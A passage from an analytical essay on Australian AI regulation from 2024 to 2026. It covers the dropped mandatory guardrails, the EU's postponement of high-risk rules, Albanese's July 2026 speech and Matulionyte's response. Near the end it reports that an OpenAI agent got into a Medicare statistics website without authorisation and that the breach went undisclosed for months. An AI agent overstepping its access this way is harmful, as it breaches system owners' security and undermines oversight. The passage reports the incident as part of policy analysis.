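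Two of the information industry association's criticisms of the AI Act are weaker. It feared that the definition of AI would catch the sum function in a spreadsheet, but recital 12 of the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The same exclusion would leave a scheme like Robodebt outside the Act. The association also objected that the Act measures risk by computing power, with a threshold that will soon be out of date. But that threshold only creates a presumption that a GPAI model poses systemic risk, and the Commission can change it.

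The two sides disagree about liability. The association complained that the EU's new product liability rules let courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when a case is too technical for the claimant to prove. It expected more lawsuits and less innovation. Weatherall and colleagues had suggested such a presumption because they thought victims would usually lose without one. Neither submission offers evidence on how many claims such a rule would produce, or how many of them would be justified.

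They also disagreed about secrecy. The association said that disclosing training data would expose trade secrets and do little to help deployers judge whether a model suited their purpose, and that testing the outputs was better. Weatherall and colleagues accepted that some information must stay confidential, but described a New South Wales case in which trade secrets were a key reason for refusing a man information about an algorithm used in a social housing decision. They proposed disclosure to regulators or independent experts where publication would reveal too much.

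The association supported a narrow version of the framework law, with requirements for testing, transparency and accountability and an effective regulatory body. It also wanted a short list of restricted uses, several of them close to the EU's bans. But it would have treated AI as high-risk only where there was a "clear and imminent threat of harm". Biased hiring software would probably not meet that test, since the harm builds up over many separate rejections.

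The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) supported an AI Act. So did Science and Technology Australia (2024), which thought that principles combined with a list of high-risk uses would give researchers and industry more certainty. The consumer group CHOICE also wanted an Act, along with an AI commissioner and reforms to consumer and privacy law.

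The Productivity Commission took a firmer line in its final report on the digital economy, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). It called AI-specific regulation a "last resort", to be used only where neither existing law nor technology-neutral rules can deal with the harm, and named the EU's AI Act and the Australian guardrails as examples of what to avoid. It thought AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3 percent over ten years, worth roughly A$116 billion in extra GDP, though with considerable uncertainty.

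That figure estimates what AI may add to the economy, but not how much the guardrails would have reduced that gain, so it cannot show that they were too expensive. The Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) argued that Australia needed proactive regulation to make sure individuals shared in the gains. The commission did ask the government to complete, publish and act on its reviews of gaps in the law as soon as possible, and to start any missing reviews immediately. Its policy of filling only proven gaps depends on these reviews, because it protects nobody while the gaps go unexamined.

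The commission had also argued in 2024 that Australia should usually adopt international rules for AI, since it imports most of the technology and sells into larger markets. That argument counts against unusual Australian requirements and the more original parts of the 2024 submission. It is weaker against rules that match the EU's, which Australian companies must follow anyway if they sell AI systems there.

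### The gene technology alternative

Australia could also model an AI law on its own gene technology regime. The Gene Technology Act 2000 prohibits work with genetically modified organisms unless the work is licensed or falls into a class that the law treats more lightly. An independent regulator assesses the risks and prepares a plan to manage them before issuing a licence. A similar regime for AI would solve the problem of developers underrating the risks of their own systems, because the regulator would make the decision.

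Licensing would also be stricter than the EU's AI Act, under which most high-risk systems need no government licence. It might work for a small number of very powerful models, but would be much less practical for every employer's hiring software. It would again define the law by the technology it covers, which both the Productivity Commission and the 2023 group advised against. Weatherall and colleagues did compare AI with gene editing, nuclear technology and cloning, as earlier technologies with unpredictable effects, and noted that several such technologies had been subject to limits on who could deploy them and how.

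## How policy changed in 2025 and 2026, and how she judged it

The Australian Government chose none of its three options for writing the guardrails into law. Ed Husic, the minister who had led the work, lost the industry portfolio to Tim Ayres in a reshuffle in May 2025, and in December the government decided to rely on existing laws. The EU kept its AI Act but postponed the most demanding part. Matulionyte compared the two approaches in July 2026, four months before Australia changed its policy again.

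### Australia drops the guardrails

The government set out its new policy on 2 December 2025 in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025). The government argued that Australia has strong, mostly technology-neutral laws that apply to AI, and that regulators should stay responsible for AI in their own sectors because they know them best. It would add targeted laws where particular harms required them. It also wanted to give businesses certainty and attract investment. By its count, companies had announced investment plans for Australian data centres between 2023 and 2025 that could grow to more than A$100 billion.

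Targeted changes already under way or under consideration included an updated Privacy Act, limits on "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and a consistent legal framework for automated decisions by government. Businesses received voluntary guidance with six recommended practices. A new AI Safety Institute would test AI models, monitor harms and advise ministers and regulators, but enforcement stayed with the existing regulators.

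The guardrails came out of two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, which found existing laws inadequate. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, complains that the government abandoned them with almost no explanation and never acknowledged the contradiction. The complaint is fair, because even if existing laws apply to AI, as the government now argues, it found in January 2024 that those laws do too little to prevent harm, as the example of the biased CV scanner shows.

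Still, a gap in the law does not prove that the guardrails were the right way to fill it. Some newer evidence also supported the government. A Treasury review in October 2025 found consumer law broadly fit to deal with AI. Evidence from healthcare supported the government less. The plan lists the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's review among the government's actions on AI harms, but that review had suggested using the guardrails to fill gaps.

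Academics disagreed about the decision in the Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025). Niloufer Selvadurai, Matulionyte's colleague at Macquarie's law school, welcomed an approach that starts by looking for gaps in existing law. Javaan Chahl, an engineer at the University of South Australia, thought it almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without including ordinary software. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, asked why Australia could do without new rules if Europe needed them.

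Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney liked the idea of amending existing laws but doubted it would happen. The Treasury had consulted in 2024 on unfair trading practices and new competition rules, but neither consultation had yet led to legislation. Later events gave his doubt some support. In July 2026 Fraser noted that a second round of privacy reform, on which the government had promised to consult in 2024, was still pending. The regulation of automated government decisions, which the Robodebt royal commission had recommended in July 2023, was also pending.

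The government held to its position in the first half of 2026. In February it scrapped a planned advisory body of AI experts after spending 15 months and A$200,000 on it, according to Fraser. In May the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, said there was no single AI regulator because AI was in "every single part of our economy", according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026).

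### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

The EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

One reason for the change was a lack of technical standards. If a developer follows the EU's "harmonised standards", its system is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the high-risk AI standards, first in April 2025 and then in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026. Weatherall and colleagues had noted in 2023 that Australia lacked such a network of standards bodies, but the EU's was not ready either.

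| Rules | Date in the Act as adopted | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of synthetic content by certain systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Other transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
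| Bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

Most of the remaining rules took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, along with the Commission's power to fine developers of GPAI models. The bans on practices such as social scoring had applied since February 2025.

The amendments also simplified documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies and some slightly larger ones. The AI Office gained new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Machinery moved out of the full high-risk regime, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write the same high-risk requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

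The change for machinery is a small move towards the sectoral law that Matulionyte favoured in 2024, though the content still comes from the horizontal Act. The change resembles the framework law that Australia had considered.

How much the EU weakened its law is debatable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on its vote in June, describes the main provisions and the risk-based approach as intact. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) largely agrees, but complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only bought itself time. Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

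For people affected by AI, though, the sixteen-month delay is a loss. In December 2026 a company can sell CV-ranking software in Paris without doing the bias checks that the AI Act will require, much as it can in Sydney. European data protection law still applies in Paris, and the developer, unlike one in Australia, has a deadline for complying with the Act.

### Albanese's speech and her article

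On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "Australian Standards for AI" at the University of Sydney. In the speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) promised legislation early in 2027. Large new data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of their grid connections, put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, and use as little water as possible. Artists and journalists would keep control over the use of their work in AI training. An Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the design of the standards and the work of other ministers.

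Albanese did not revive the guardrails. He said that the government would not try to legislate for every possible risk, because doing so could lose Australia investment.

Matulionyte (2026) responded the same day in The Conversation with *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?* She calls the office and the standards "a good starting point" but adds that nobody yet knows how, or how well, the government will carry them out. She thinks Albanese's claim that Australia would be the first country with a single national framework is "overstated", since the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and set up its own AI Office.

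She notes that the EU was weakening parts of the AI Act and postponing deadlines after developers complained that strict rules slowed them down. South Korea had a much less strict law for "high impact" AI, and Japan had chosen voluntary guidance. She concludes that Australia's decision to avoid "hard regulation", such as the mandatory guardrails, and rely on softer standards and coordination "appears to align with international trends".

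In the article, Matulionyte reports that the guardrails were dropped but does not call this fair or wise. She does say so when she approves of a policy. For example, she calls the government's refusal to let AI developers train on copyright works for free "fair", even though she thinks it sets Australia apart from the United States, the EU and Japan. She also does not call for the guardrails' return or mention the 2024 submission in which she supported them, so the article does not show that she has changed her mind.

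Her three examples support a narrower trend than the one she describes. The EU and South Korea are evidence that governments want lighter or later rules, but the EU kept its binding law and South Korea passed one. Only Japan, as she describes it, did without hard regulation. Australia went further than the EU or South Korea by dropping binding duties for high-risk AI altogether.

"Softer standards" is also misleading. Albanese described the planned framework as "clear, consistent and mandatory", and Matulionyte herself reports that it would create a legal obligation for data centre operators. The phrase makes more sense if she meant that the standards would do little to regulate how AI systems treat people, since a data centre could meet every rule on power and water while running biased hiring software.

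Her criticism of the "first country" claim depends on what Albanese was claiming. He said Australia would be the first country to bring "these issues" into a single framework, and Matulionyte's quotation replaces "these" with "[AI]". In the speech, the sentence follows a passage about where data centres are built and how much energy and water they use. The Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests*, a media release from the same day, describes a framework for "large data centres and AI training". The AI Act does not regulate where data centres are built or require their owners to pay for new power supply, so it does not disprove this narrower claim.

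But Albanese also talked about jobs, schools, defence and national security, and listeners could easily have taken him to mean AI in general. If he did, Matulionyte's objection is correct, and South Korea's law is an even better counterexample than the EU's because South Korea, unlike the EU, is a country. Vitomir Kovanović of Adelaide University, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Albanese announces Office of AI*, also pointed to the EU and called the announcement about three years late.

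She also draws too sharp a contrast on copyright. EU law allows commercial text and data mining, but rights holders can opt out. In the United States, courts are still deciding when developers may train on protected work without permission.

She ends by asking for "much more work and leadership" on the risks of AI, listing misinformation and deceptive deepfakes, anti-democratic propaganda, unsafe health apps and threats to public security. She does not say which of these need new legislation. Of these risks, unsafe health apps are closest to her own research.

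Five days later the government published its own list, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. According to Baker McKenzie, a law firm, the five priorities were:

- a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies design for safety and act against potential harm
- further privacy reform
- AI safety at work
- a review of consumer protection against surveillance pricing and purchases made by AI agents
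- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies

The duty of care could cover some of the harms on Matulionyte's list, depending on how Parliament writes it. The framework for federal agencies covers the same subject as the submission she signed in February 2025. Fraser thought most of the priorities were old promises but was somewhat hopeful about the duty of care, because it could apply to many kinds of technology and harm. In August Parliament also appointed a joint committee to examine whether existing laws were adequate for AI, with a report due on 30 November.

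### A regulator for the most capable models

The next change in policy followed a security breach that the government did not know about when Albanese gave his speech. On 18 June 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human direction, got into a public website of statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a generic public inbox. The company apologised for the breach and its slow response. Albanese called the direct consequences minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

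On 10 November he announced plans for an AI safety regulator and binding standards. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, reports that they would apply to every "frontier" AI company operating in Australia, meaning those with the most advanced models. The companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
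- identify and reduce the serious risks of their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions
- allow independent assessments of their models
- publish and maintain a safety and security framework
- adapt as the technology and the rules change

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments and that the regulator could impose "significant penalties", though the government has not said how large. The standards would go into the same legislation as the rules on data centres and copyright, so none of them is binding yet.

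Australia is therefore planning hard regulation after all, but the regulator that was announced in November would supervise only frontier companies. The guardrails would have applied across the economy, and the central body that Matulionyte and her co-authors requested in 2024 would have kept that whole system up to date.

The November plan would probably impose no duties on a small firm that sells CV-ranking software or on an employer that uses it. If the software runs on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to manage serious risks, but it is unclear whether those include unfair rankings of job applicants. Unlike the guardrails, the six standards also don't require anyone to tell applicants that AI is in use or to give them a way to challenge the result.

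The plan has much more in common with Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets similar duties for GPAI models with systemic risk. Albanese again called Australia a "first mover", but this was harder to defend in November than in July because the EU already had binding rules on the same subject. Australia would go further than the EU, however, if it adopted the criminal penalties the government is considering.

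Those penalties come from a review of the Medicare breach. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider options for reforming the criminal law. One option is to make it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that its model then causes. This would make companies liable for failing to reduce risks, as Weatherall and colleagues had wanted in 2023, but through prosecution, which would not by itself compensate anyone.

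The case for some new law is fairly strong here, even by the standards of the Productivity Commission, which wanted AI-specific rules only as a last resort. McGuirk reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. Offences written for human hackers may depend on what someone knew or intended, which is hard to establish when an agent acts in a way its developer did not plan. Parliament could fix part of this by amending the general criminal law, but a duty to report incidents would need a separate rule. Without one, the government did not learn for three months that someone else's software had been inside its website.

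Enforcement will depend on whether Australia has people who can test these models. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the plan. The AI Safety Institute started with a budget of A$29.9 million over four years. Fraser considered that too little in July, before the government gave the institute the job of assessing frontier models for a regulator.
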